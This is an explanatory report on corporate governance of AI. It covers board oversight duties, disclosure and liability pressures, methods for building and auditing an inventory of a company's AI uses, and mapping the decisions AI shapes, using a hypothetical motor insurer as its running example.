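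Shareholders have been suing boards over AI, mostly about training data. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Before retiring, Tim Cook sued in copyright shareholder derivative lawsuit* (2026) counted five suits by mid-August that accuse directors and officers of approving or concealing copyright infringement. *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in November a shareholder accused Alphabet's board of ignoring warnings about unlawful training. *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout Risks* (Corso, 2026) describes a suit against Oracle's board, now in the Delaware court, as a dispute over spending on data centres. All of these claims are still allegations, and none concerns a board that lost track of which decisions its company had handed to software.

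The law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI will change the evidence in such a case but not the legal standard. Companies now use AI to screen transactions and filter internal complaints, so a model can determine which warnings people see. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning they never saw, but if they learn that the screening is missing warnings and do nothing, a court may infer bad faith. Matera points out that a fall in alerts can be as worrying as a rise. If the motor insurer's fraud alerts halved after a software update, its directors should ask whether fraud had fallen or the model had stopped catching it.

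### Britain's declaration on controls

Boards of companies listed in London will soon be expected to say publicly whether their controls work. The UK Corporate Governance Code covers those listed as commercial companies or closed-ended investment funds, which must comply with each provision or explain why not. Under Provision 29, the board reviews risk management and internal controls at least once a year and declares in the annual report whether the material controls were effective at the balance sheet date, describing any that were not. The provision applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2026. A company whose year ends in December will first make this declaration for its controls as they stood on 31 December 2026, in a report published in 2027.

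The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which is responsible for the Code, leaves each board to decide which controls are material. The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* says most companies seem to have identified 30 to 50, and some financial firms more. RSM UK's *Internal controls requirements of the UK Corporate Governance Code* quotes the FRC's examples of material controls, which include controls over new technologies such as AI. The FRC's non-binding *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) also suggests that directors ask whether the company and its supply chain use emerging technologies.

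The list is so short that most AI use cases will have no controls on it. At the motor insurer, the handlers' review of the claims system's assessments probably belongs on the list, because it is the main safeguard against wrong payments. Every file carries a handler's approval, so the control would look effective on paper. But the handlers have so little time that an approval is weak evidence of a proper review, and a board that relied on the approvals would be declaring the control effective without knowing whether it works.

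These declarations give investors limited information. The FRC does not expect companies to list their material controls or describe how they tested them. If a control failed in May and the company repaired it by December, the company need not report the failure unless it became public.

### What investors ask and what companies disclose

Large investors often take voting advice from proxy advisers, and Glass Lewis is one of the biggest. Weil's *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026) summarises when Glass Lewis may oppose directors. It may do so over AI only where an AI-related incident has occurred and there is evidence that poor oversight or management of AI caused material harm to shareholders. Glass Lewis then decides case by case whether to oppose individual directors.

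Glass Lewis is stricter about environmental and social issues, where it may oppose directors of large American companies just for not disclosing the board's role in overseeing them. Weil lists no equivalent rule for AI, so a board can avoid opposition over AI until something goes wrong. Even this common standard may not last, because Glass Lewis will stop issuing a single set of voting policies for everyone from 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*.

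Investors also sue companies over AI. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) reports Cornerstone Research's count of AI-related securities class actions, in which investors claim that a company misled them. There were seven in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. Judges have dismissed many of them. A common accusation is "AI washing", which means exaggerating how much AI a company uses or what the AI can do.

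CVS Health, the American pharmacy and health insurance group, faces the opposite accusation. Investors allege that it improperly denied claims using AI and prior authorisation (the approval of treatment in advance), then credited its good results to other things. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in New York trimmed the case but let the rest proceed (Law360, *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*). BFA (2026), the law firm acting for the investors, quotes the judge's remark that automated reviews and prior authorisations had yielded "a whopping $1.1 billion in savings". The judge found the claims strong enough to proceed but did not decide whether CVS had done anything wrong.

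The CVS case is still the most directly relevant to a decision map. Suppose the motor insurer's average payment fell by 5% after a model update and its profits rose. A finance director who did not know about the update might sincerely tell investors that careful claims handling was the reason.

Company filings often mention AI but give investors little idea of how much a company relies on AI decisions. The Conference Board, a business research group, counts the S&P 500 companies that report AI as a risk in their annual filings. The share rose from 12% in 2023 to 58% in 2024, according to Vien (2025) in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*. For 2025, Jones (2025) found 72% in filings available by 15 August, in *AI risks disclosure 2025*. The group's later figure for that year, published in April 2026, was 83%, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks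 Surges* (2026). Disclosure has also risen among large European companies since 2023, according to The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026).

These figures count mentions of risk and don't measure dependence, so a company that fears a rival's chatbot counts the same as one that could not pay its customers without AI. According to Vien, companies worry most about their reputation, and the dangers they cite range from competitors to AI that invents facts.

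It is even harder to learn what boards see, because companies publish their directors' skills but not their board papers. The Conference Board found that the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while 51% had disclosed expertise in technology generally. These figures are weak evidence of what boards receive, since a director needs no special expertise to read an inventory. Surveys of directors could show how many boards receive one, but many of the consultancies that run such surveys also sell governance advice. Supervisors do see board papers. APRA found that boards lean on vendor presentations, which suggests that some directors, even at large financial firms, were getting something much less useful than an inventory.

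### What liability insurers want to know

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance helps pay the costs when someone sues a company's directors or managers personally. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) explains why AI worries D&O insurers. In April 2026 a shareholder sued 14 current and former directors and officers of Adobe, after authors had sued the company over its training data. Lawsuits about privacy, discrimination or injuries could lead to suits against directors and officers in the same way. Gallagher's *AI IP Litigation and the New Frontier of D&O Risk* adds that lawyers prefer highly valued companies, because they need a large loss to make a case worthwhile. Gallagher is an insurance broker and gains when directors worry, but its point about lawyers' incentives is sound.

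Insurers can exclude AI-related claims from their policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A company offered such an exclusion needs to know which of its systems are generative to work out what cover it would lose. The motor insurer, for example, might lose cover for the customer letters its assistant drafts but keep it for its repair estimates.

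Insurers can also ask more questions before they issue a policy, and a wrong answer can put the cover at risk. If a form asked whether AI makes decisions about customers, the motor insurer's claims manager could easily write "no", because a handler approves every payment. After a large claim, the liability insurer might look at how long handlers spend on each file and dispute that answer.

### Management's own reasons

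Managers would have good reasons to map their dependence on AI even if nobody outside the company asked, most obviously to keep the business running when a system fails. Suppose a handler at the motor insurer needs 30 minutes to assess a claim without the AI system. A day's 500 claims would then take 250 hours, the work of 32 handlers instead of the present eight. A manager who knows this before an outage has time to prepare.

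The same calculation helps when the supplier raises its price. Without AI, the insurer would need 24 more handlers, so it might keep paying until the annual fee approached their combined salaries, and the supplier can work this out too. An insurer that keeps a few more people able to assess claims, or prepares a second system, is in a stronger position to negotiate when the contract comes up for renewal. An inventory also reveals easier savings, such as two departments paying for tools that do the same work.

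Finally, the company may want to stop using an AI system, perhaps because the system treats some customers unfairly or because a competitor buys the supplier. If managers don't know which decisions depend on the system, they can't say how long it would take to stop using it or what that would cost, so the company keeps it by default.

### How much a board needs to see

There is a reasonable case against giving all this detail to directors. Directors who receive a register with hundreds of entries may argue about individual tools, which is management's job, and have less time for the few that matter. The register could also hurt them in court. Shareholders of a Delaware company can demand to see certain records before they sue, and Coleman and colleagues say that board minutes are among the first documents they receive. Directors who had accepted a register of 300 systems would find it hard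 to claim later that they didn't know about the one that failed.

Delaware law does not require directors to take the register. The 1996 Caremark ruling said that directors need not possess "detailed information about all aspects" of the company and left the level of detail to their judgement. The Delaware Supreme Court cited that passage in the Blue Bell case. Extensive records helped Boeing's directors win, which shows that the fear of creating a paper trail is overdone. Minutes help most when they show directors asking questions. Coleman and colleagues contrast a minute that notes a technology update with one in which directors question a backlog in testing an underwriting model and request written answers within 30 days.

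A board therefore needs a short summary of the important uses of AI and thresholds at which management must report back. Coleman and colleagues, lawyers who sell advice to companies, want these thresholds in writing and lower than for other operational risks, because AI is new. They should not be too low, since a board that hears about every small error will soon stop reading the reports. A useful threshold for the motor insurer would have been any extension of the claims system to a new type of claim. The board would then have heard about the move from windscreens to dented doors while the insurer still had enough people who could assess claims themselves.

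The directors should set the thresholds themselves. If management decides case by case what to report, the board may get only the favourable reports, as Blue Bell's board did. The full register can stay with management.

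## Finding every AI system in use

Management needs a full list of the company's AI uses before it can pick out the few that the board should hear about, and usually no single department can provide one. The purchasing team knows which tools the company pays for and the engineers know which ones they built, but only the staff know which ones they open in a browser. The company has to search in several places, merge the results and estimate how much it has missed. Governments have published such inventories for years and auditors have checked some of them, so these inventories are the best evidence of what goes wrong.

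### What counts as one entry

An inventory can list models, systems, use cases or agents, and each choice hides something.

A list of models suits the specialists who test them, but a company that buys its software often doesn't know which model is inside, and a dozen products may run on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A list of systems is easier to compile because systems have names, contracts and logins, but it doesn't show how many jobs each system does.

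A list of use cases comes closest to what a company needs to know about dependence, since it shows what the AI is for, but it doesn't show what the uses have in common. Suppose six departments at the motor insurer rely on the same writing assistant, with one using it to draft customer letters and another to summarise legal advice. Each entry would look like a minor convenience, but if the supplier withdrew the assistant, all six uses would stop on the same day. Use cases are also hard to count consistently. The personnel department could record "recruitment" as one use or split it into writing advertisements, sorting applications and scheduling interviews, so a rising total may only mean that people have started to split uses more finely.

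The Financial Stability Board reports that some banks that reuse an agent in several use cases record the permitted uses and known risks of each agent as well as of each use case. More mature organisations certify an agent for use within set limits and put the certificate in the inventory. This makes sense because an agent brings its powers to every use case. If the insurer's complaints team borrowed the filing agent from claims, it would also acquire a tool that can alter every customer folder. But a list of agents alone would not show which business processes would suffer without them.

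A practical inventory uses the use case as its main entry and keeps a second, shorter list of systems and agents, each with its own identifier. Each use case lists the identifiers of the systems and agents it runs on, so sorting by identifier shows, for example, that six entries depend on one assistant. Two sheets of a spreadsheet are enough, and the second should include the name of the model behind each system if the supplier has disclosed it.

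### Where to draw the line

Office software now contains so much AI that a list of every instance would be useless. The US government ran into this problem with the inventories of AI use cases that most federal agencies must publish each year. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) named 20 common uses that an agency may report once for the whole organisation. According to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), these include transcribing meetings, drafting documents, generating code, sorting incoming email and unlocking phones by face recognition. Other uses generally need their own entry, including AI inside another product, AI that a contractor supplies, and uses still in development or on trial. Agencies that are unsure should "err on the side of inclusion".

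A company could borrow this rule if it changed the exception. OMB still requires a separate entry for a common use that is "high-impact", meaning that it seriously affects people's rights or safety. Being essential to the agency's work is not enough to require one. Under the same rule, a company whose post room relies on AI to sort its mail could list that AI under the shared line for email. In a map of dependence, a common use needs its own entry if work would stop without it, or if its output influences a decision about a customer, an employee or a significant sum of money.

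Experiments need a rule too. OMB leaves out basic and applied research, unless the research aims at an application for the agency's own use or the AI already influences decisions about individuals. Under an equivalent rule, an analyst at the insurer could try a new model on old claims without registering it, but would have to register it once anyone planned to use it in the company's operations or used it on a live claim.

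When nobody can tell whether a product contains AI or only follows written rules, the company should list it and mark the entry as unconfirmed. A mistaken entry can be deleted later, but the company may have no reason to look again at a product it wrongly left out.

### What to record

The table applies the full documentation list in the Financial Stability Board's June draft, with an identifier added, to the motor insurer's claims system.

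| Field | Entry for the claims system |
|---|---|
| Identifier | UC-014 |
| Purpose | Estimates the payment on each new claim |
| Origin, and reason for choosing it | Bought from a supplier, which could deliver sooner than the insurer's own engineers |
| Approved and prohibited uses | Approved for estimating payments; prohibited for refusing claims |
| Accountable people | Claims manager for the use, head of technology for the software |
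| Who it affects | Every customer who claims, about 10,000 a month |
| Data | Photographs, garage estimates, records of past repairs |
| Dependencies | The cloud service that hosts it and the link to the bank |
| Assumptions and limits | Unreliable for vintage cars |
| Materiality, risk and safeguards | High materiality, high risk; a handler reviews each payment |
| Stage | In use; scope extended from windscreens to all claims |
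| Test results | Last tested in March |
| Supplier's documents | Description of the model, acceptable-use policy, notices of changes |

Under a framework that the US Treasury announced in February 2026, financial firms would also record the sensitivity of the data and the regulatory impact of the use, according to Vixio's *United States Advances Artificial Intelligence Governance Architecture for Financial Services* (2026). The date each entry was last checked is also worth recording, because without it nobody can tell whether the entry is out of date.

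An agent's entry needs a few more fields. The banks in the Financial Stability Board's case study record each agent's identifier, its components, its guardrails and the tools it can access. For the insurer's filing agent, the guardrails field would list the actions that need a person's approval.

A long form can produce incomplete records, though. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that most entries in the 2025 federal inventory give no details of how the agency obtained or built the system, and that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lack some of the risk information that OMB requires. A company would do better to ask for five things at the start (purpose, system, owner, people affected and stage) and require the rest only where materiality or risk is high.

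The wording of an inventory's fields matters as much as their number. The US Department of Homeland Security uses a face-recognition app in immigration enforcement, and its AI inventory includes a question on whether anyone monitors the app for harm to privacy or civil rights. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) quotes the answer: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". The answer includes no monitoring results. A field that requires the date and finding of the latest check is much harder to fill in without giving any results.

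Questions about decisions are the easiest to dodge, so an inventory does better to ask whether AI plays any part in a decision than whether it is the main basis for one. A federal use counts as high-impact only if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision with serious effects. *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a FedScoop article, reports that agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the federal inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies had justified this by saying that the AI was not the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, considers it much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. The insurer's claims manager could truthfully say that the system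 is not the principal basis for payments, but could not deny that the handler sees its figure first. The decision map covers how far the decision follows that figure.

### Where to look

No single source finds everything, and the sources fail in different ways.

| Source | What it finds well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | What people use their tools for | AI that staff don't recognise or prefer to hide |
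| Purchasing records | Products with their own contract or invoice | Free tools, in-house systems, and AI added to older products |
| Sign-in and network logs | Online tools that staff reach from company accounts and devices | Tools on personal phones, and the purpose of each use |
| Code scans | Calls to AI services in software that the company writes | Bought products, and code that engineers keep elsewhere |
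| Questions to vendors | AI inside products the company already has | Vendors that don't reply, and features they add later |

A survey works better if it asks which tools draft, summarise, score, rank, forecast or recommend something than if it asks "do you use AI?" The insurer's handlers, for example, would probably not think of their claims system as AI. The survey should also go to the people who do the work and not only to their managers, who may describe the official procedure rather than what people actually do.

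Searching purchasing records for the letters "AI" is quick, but it can miss systems. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, the US agency that backs loans to small firms, reported that the agency had left a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans out of its AI inventory. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) connects the pilot with a $300,000 contract that the agency had signed in January with Palantir, a data-analysis company. Federal contracting documents called it "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", which does not mention AI. Someone reading through the year's contracts to check what each new product did would still have had good reason to ask about it. The same check is useful for expense claims, where small subscriptions to AI tools tend to end up.

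Logs can show that forty people opened a chatbot last month, but not whether they were checking spelling or drafting refusals to customers, so someone has to ask a few of them. Logs also often miss AI inside approved software, because the traffic goes to the same supplier as before. A company should check what privacy and employment law allows before it searches staff logs.

For software that a company builds itself, the best source may be records that its engineers already keep. Many teams use monitoring services that log each call to a language model, including which model answered and which program made the call. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes scanning these logs automatically and registering any undeclared system. It argues that the logs provide a more complete and current inventory than any maintained by hand. That is plausible for systems that send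 data to a monitoring service. But an engineer who connects a model over a weekend with a personal account may not have set up any monitoring, and the company most needs to find such projects. The logs also don't show what happens to the model's output.

Agents may become easier to find than other AI because they need permissions to act. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) describes how Google now offers a registry of agents and how Microsoft and Amazon offer identity services for them. A company that runs its agents on one of these platforms can start from the platform's list, but the list won't include agents that staff build elsewhere.

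Questions to vendors need to be precise, since "does your product use AI?" is likely to get only marketing material or a denial. The insurer could ask the supplier of its accounting software which features infer from data, whether any are on by default, what they produce, and how the supplier will announce new ones. It makes sense to begin with the products that critical operations rely on.

The company should record which source found each use and run the staff survey before staff see the log results. Both precautions take almost no effort, and the estimate of what is missing depends on them.

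### AI that nobody approved

Unapproved AI, or shadow AI, is the hardest to find because some of the people who know about it have a reason to keep quiet. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 2025, almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 57% said they had hidden their use of AI or passed off its output as their own. In a British survey that Microsoft published in October 2025, 71% of employees said they had used AI tools at work that their employer had not approved. Microsoft benefits from a high figure because it sells approved alternatives, but the larger survey also found that unapproved use is common.

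These surveys are good evidence that a register of approved tools is incomplete, but they do not show how many important uses it lacks, because they count people rather than uses. If 71% of the insurer's staff secretly used one chatbot to correct their spelling, the inventory would lack a single minor entry. If one handler pasted injury reports into a private account to summarise them, the inventory would lack a far more important entry, but the percentage would hardly change.

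Unapproved AI can include product features as well as chatbots. Bandara and colleagues describe engineers who connect to a model with a personal or team account, build an experiment and later turn it into a feature of a live product without a formal security review. Such a feature may affect every customer, while the handler's private summaries affect only the claims they work on.

Technical restrictions on unapproved tools, which APRA found many firms lacked, reduce data leakage. But they can make the inventory less complete if staff switch to their phones, where the company can't log what they use. A company that wants to know what its staff use should first announce a period in which they can report any tool without penalty, and then block the dangerous ones. It should also ask what each tool was for. If a claims handler used a chatbot because there was no time to read a 40-page injury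 report, banning the chatbot would leave the insurer with the same problem and less information about it.

When staff report an AI tool, the company should add it to the inventory immediately, with the status "unapproved, under review". If the company waits for a decision on each tool before recording it, the inventory will leave out the uses that nobody has assessed.

### Estimating how many uses are missing

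Suppose the motor insurer's staff survey finds 120 AI uses, and its logs show 90 once someone has established what each tool is for. If 60 uses appear in both, the insurer has found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different uses. It still needs a rough estimate of how many it has missed.

Biologists face the same problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see what share of it carries a mark. Here the survey plays the part of the first catch and the logs the second. The logs picked up 60 of the survey's 120 uses, which is half. If they pick up half of all uses, then the 90 they found must be half of the total:

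120 × 90 / 60 = 180

The survey and logs together found 150 of an estimated 180 uses, so about 30 are missing. The miss rates give the same result. The survey found 60 of the 90 uses in the logs, so it misses one third. The logs miss half. Together they miss one third of one half, or one sixth, and one sixth of 180 is 30.

The calculation assumes that a use found in the survey is no more likely than any other to appear in the logs. This is usually false in a company. Staff readily mention a writing assistant that the company has promoted, and they open it through the company's sign-in page, so it appears in both sources. A handler's private chatbot on a private phone tends to appear in neither. Because the two sources overlap heavily on the uses that are easy to find, each looks more thorough than it is, and the estimate comes out too low.

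The error can be large. Suppose the insurer really has 300 uses, 100 prominent and 200 obscure. The survey finds 80% of the prominent ones and 20% of the obscure ones, or 80 + 40 = 120 uses. The logs find 70% and 10%, or 70 + 20 = 90. The overlap is 70% of the survey's 80 prominent uses plus 10% of its 40 obscure ones, or 56 + 4 = 60. These are the numbers the insurer started with, so the formula still gives a total of 180, which implies that 30 uses are missing. In fact 150 are missing, and 144 of those are obscure.

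The estimate can also be too high. If the survey lists "letter drafting" and the logs list the assistant by its brand name, someone may count one use as two. Failing to match ten of the 60 shared uses would raise the estimate to 120 × 90 / 50 = 216. The estimate is also too high if the two sources tend to catch different uses, for example when the survey covers the claims department and the logs mostly cover engineers.

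An insurer with these figures should therefore treat 180 as a probable minimum and not tell its board that the inventory is 83% complete. It can test the figure by spending a day with each of two or three teams and going through every tool the staff open. If the formula is right, about five in six of the uses found will already be in the inventory. If only half are, the total is much closer to 300. The insurer would learn more from these few days than from a second survey of the whole company, which would mostly find the prominent uses again.

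### How government inventories have fared

The US federal inventory is the largest public test of whether an organisation can list its AI. For 2025 it contains 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Government Executive puts the increase over 2024 at 105%, while FedScoop puts it at nearly 70%. The percentages differ because Government Executive uses an early 2024 count of 1,757. The 2024 inventory eventually reached 2,133, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. These totals exclude the Department of Defense, which had 378 uses in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress.

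Much of the growth came from better counting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425 when it started including research and development projects, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use of AI had not changed much. Those 407 extra entries make up more than a quarter of the government's total increase. A company should check whether better counting explains a steep rise in its AI use before reporting that rise to its board.

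Audits of federal agencies' AI inventories have found gaps and errors. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that only five of 20 agencies had given comprehensive information on every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the Department of Homeland Security did not verify whether its entries were correct, and that one of the two cybersecurity uses it had listed was not AI. Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that the department's inspector general later found it had no formal process to identify, review and validate the data. According to EconoTimes, the inspector general also found 66 uses that were on the department's internal list but missing from the public one, without a formal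 justification. By February 2026 GAO was satisfied that the department's inventory contained the required information, although that finding did not cover whether the systems worked.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration released its first inventory of AI uses in March 2026, although requirements to do so had been in development since 2020. Officials could not determine why there had been none before, and cited missing documents and turnover among the staff responsible. The agency had used a machine-learning tool against loan fraud since at least 2021, and an internal list for 2024 contained 21 uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The new inventory was still incomplete, because it omitted a fraud pilot.

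Listing an AI system in an inventory does not guarantee that anyone has assessed or tested it. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, had 225 AI uses in its inventory in December 2025. Its inspector general examined five high-impact uses that help the agency select its workload. Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no record of data quality tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Staff said they had checked the data and found it fit for use. They may well have, but without records neither an auditor nor a new colleague can confirm it.

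Britain and the Netherlands publish registers to let the public see where government uses algorithms. In Britain, public bodies fill in a standard record for tools that influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. The government made this compulsory for central departments in February 2024. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025. That is very few for a whole government, but there was no second list to compare it with, so we can't tell how many records were missing.

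The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and reported in October 2024 that they had 433 systems, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the public algorithm register. Registration was not compulsory and the 433 included experiments, so most of the gap was not a breach of any rule. Still, anyone relying on the register would have missed most of the systems. A company can find gaps in its own records the same way, by checking them against a second source.

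Public inventories probably understate what an organisation knows, because officials may leave out sensitive uses. A company's private inventory doesn't have that problem, but unclear definitions, staff departures and unchecked entries would cause the same trouble in any company.

### Keeping the inventory current

An inventory starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished. The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026. By August its chief AI officer cited 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026), and a spokesperson said the additional ones would appear in the next annual inventory. Some approved uses may not have started, and agencies can withhold sensitive ones from the public list. Even so, an annual update is too slow for an organisation that approves new uses every month. An FBI board reviewed each use, so the information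 already existed. If the approval process had also created the inventory entry, the internal record would have stayed up to date without extra effort.

Every entry needs an owner who works in the business and would notice if the use changed. At the insurer, this is the claims manager, because the technology department can see that the system is running but not that handlers have stopped checking small claims. The inventory as a whole also needs an owner, who chases the others. When any of these owners leaves, someone else has to take over the role. The Internal Revenue Service lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, as FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) reports, and the Small Business Administration could no longer explain its own gaps. A simple safeguard is to add the inventory to the personnel department's checklist for resignations.

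Certain events should force an update without waiting for a scheduled review:

- someone extends the use to new customers, products or decisions;
- the supplier changes the model or adds an AI feature;
- an agent gains access to another tool or more data;
- the owner leaves, or the team that reviews the output shrinks;
- the company stops using the system.

An inventory should keep a record of retired uses. OMB requires agencies to report a retired use for one more year and never to reuse its identifier, which lets a reader follow one entry from year to year even if its name changes. Some agencies don't maintain the identifiers, so Brookings had to match entries by agency and name to compare 2024 with 2025. It matched just over 1,000.

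The company should also keep old versions of entries it changes. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security reclassified an identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and erased the risk information it had already filled in, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Anyone who lowers a rating should have to write down why, and the earlier rating should stay visible.

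Sample audits catch what the owners miss, but they need to draw samples from both inside and outside the inventory. To check existing entries, an auditor can pick some at random, visit the teams, watch the tools in use and compare what happens with the descriptions. If one entry in ten is wrong, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one wrong entry, and a sample of 30 has a 96% chance. This finds errors and entries for systems no longer in use, but it can't find omissions because the auditor only looks at what is already listed. To find omissions, the auditor has to take a random set of invoices, employees or customer letters and check for each one whether AI was involved and whether the inventory shows it.

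Some signs of a stale inventory are visible between audits. One is that no uses are ever marked as retired. About 9% of the entries in the 2025 federal inventory were retired uses, so a company with 150 entries and no retirements in a year has probably not been checking for them. Another is a planned use whose start date has passed. FedScoop reports that US immigration officers began using a translation tool for interviews in June 2025, but the public inventory listed it as not yet deployed until the following summer. Other signs are entries that all carry the same date, usually in the week before a deadline, and named owners who no longer appear in the staff directory. A company can check the owners' names every month in a few minutes.

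## Linking AI systems to the decisions they shape

A company with a complete, current AI inventory may still be unable to say who decided that a customer would get £900 for a damaged door. The inventory lists each use of AI separately, but a customer's outcome often depends on several uses together and on software that isn't AI. *Project Zero for AI Governance*, an article by the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes a customer service department where an assistant drafts replies, a model picks out high-priority customers and a bot enters refunds in the billing system. Together they determine who gets a refund, but an inventory might list only a drafting tool and a routing tool. If the bot only follows written rules, an AI inventory would leave it out, even though it issues the refunds.

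Lowenstein Sandler therefore wants companies to begin with the places where AI makes or steers decisions. After something goes wrong, regulators and courts will ask which system made the decision, with what data, on whose authority, and why nobody stopped it sooner. The firm believes most organisations could not answer, but it bases this on conversations at a security trade fair, and it sells advice on the problem. Its argument about inventories is still sound, though companies still need them. The decision map needs the names of the systems, and each record helps to check the other. A team may mention an AI tool that is missing from the inventory, or the inventory may list a system that is linked to no decision, in which case someone should ask what people do with its output.

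### Drawing the map

Linking AI systems to decisions starts with a process, such as handling a motor claim. Someone who did not design the process picks about ten finished cases, including a few that went wrong, and follows each from start to finish with the people who worked on it. A decision point is any step where the case could have gone another way and the difference would have mattered to a customer, an employee or the company. This includes steps where nobody acts, such as when a claim goes through because no fraud alert appeared.

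For each decision point, the company records the AI input, how people are involved, who is accountable and whether the company can reverse the outcome. Part of the motor insurer's map might look like this.

| Decision point | AI input | Human involvement in practice | Accountable person | Can the insurer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate for fraud? | Alert, or no alert, from the fraud model | A handler judges each alert; nobody looks at the other claims | Head of fraud | Rarely, once it has paid |
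| How much to pay on a small claim? | Estimate from the claims system (UC-014) | None | Claims manager | Yes, if the customer notices an error |
| How much to pay on any other claim? | Estimate from the claims system (UC-014) | A handler reviews the estimate | Claims manager | Yes, if the customer notices an error |
| Repair the car or write it off? | The same estimate, compared with the car's value | A handler confirms | Claims manager | No, once the car is scrap |
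| Refuse the claim? | None | A handler decides | Claims manager | Yes, on appeal |

The second row differs from the official procedure, in which a handler approves every payment. The log of opened files shows that handlers open only 3,000 of the 10,000 claims each month. They approve the other 7,000, all small, by ticking them off in a list, so the AI settles those claims alone. This also explains how eight people can handle the volume, since they have up to 25 minutes for each file they open.

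The insurer's inventory has no entry for the write-off decision. The claims system only estimates a payment, but that estimate also largely determines whether the insurer writes off the car, which it does when the repair would cost more than a set share of the car's value. The inventory notes that the system is unreliable for vintage cars, whose owners would suffer most from a mistaken write-off. Someone reading only the inventory would not learn that this unreliability affects write-offs.

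The accountable person should have the power to change how the company makes the decision, for example by ordering a second check or switching off the AI for one type of claim. Reversibility also needs more than a yes-or-no answer. The insurer can top up an underpayment at any time, but a customer who doesn't know the right figure has no reason to complain, so many underpayments will go uncorrected.

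Mapping every process at once would take too long. Lowenstein Sandler suggests first finishing the maps of three to five decisions that affect customers or employees in regulated or sensitive areas.

The map covers kinds of decision, but a company also needs a log of individual ones. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, proposes recording the AI's recommendation, the final decision, the reason for any override, the accountable reviewer, the eventual outcome, and the versions of the model, instructions and policy in force. Sarker has tested the wider framework only on simulated decisions, and warns that such records can leak confidential data, but the list of fields is still sensible. Keeping the AI's recommendation separate from the final decision is especially important. If the claims system overwrites its own estimate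 whenever a handler changes it, the insurer cannot work out how often handlers disagree with the AI.

### How much say the person has

Companies often describe human involvement as "human in the loop", a phrase that can cover almost anything. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, uses more exact terms. It issued a non-binding toolkit for supervisors on 25 May 2026 that applies to every type of AI, from older machine learning to agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). The table applies the toolkit's four levels of human involvement, as summarized by a law firm on Mondaq, to the insurer's payments.

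| Level | What the AI can do with its output | How this would work for a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human in control | Nothing by itself; the person uses the output or ignores it | A handler sets the payment and may consult the estimate |
| Human in the loop | Act only if a person approves | The system prepares the payment and sends it when a handler approves |
| Human on the loop | Act unless a person disapproves | The system pays the next day unless a handler stops it |
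| Human out of the loop | Act without any human involvement | The system pays at once |

The insurer officially has a human in the loop for every payment, but for the 7,000 small claims, the handler's approval adds so little that the human is effectively out of the loop. The map should record both the official and the observed level of human oversight, because the claims manager can fix the difference, either by restoring the review or by acknowledging that there is none and adding other checks.

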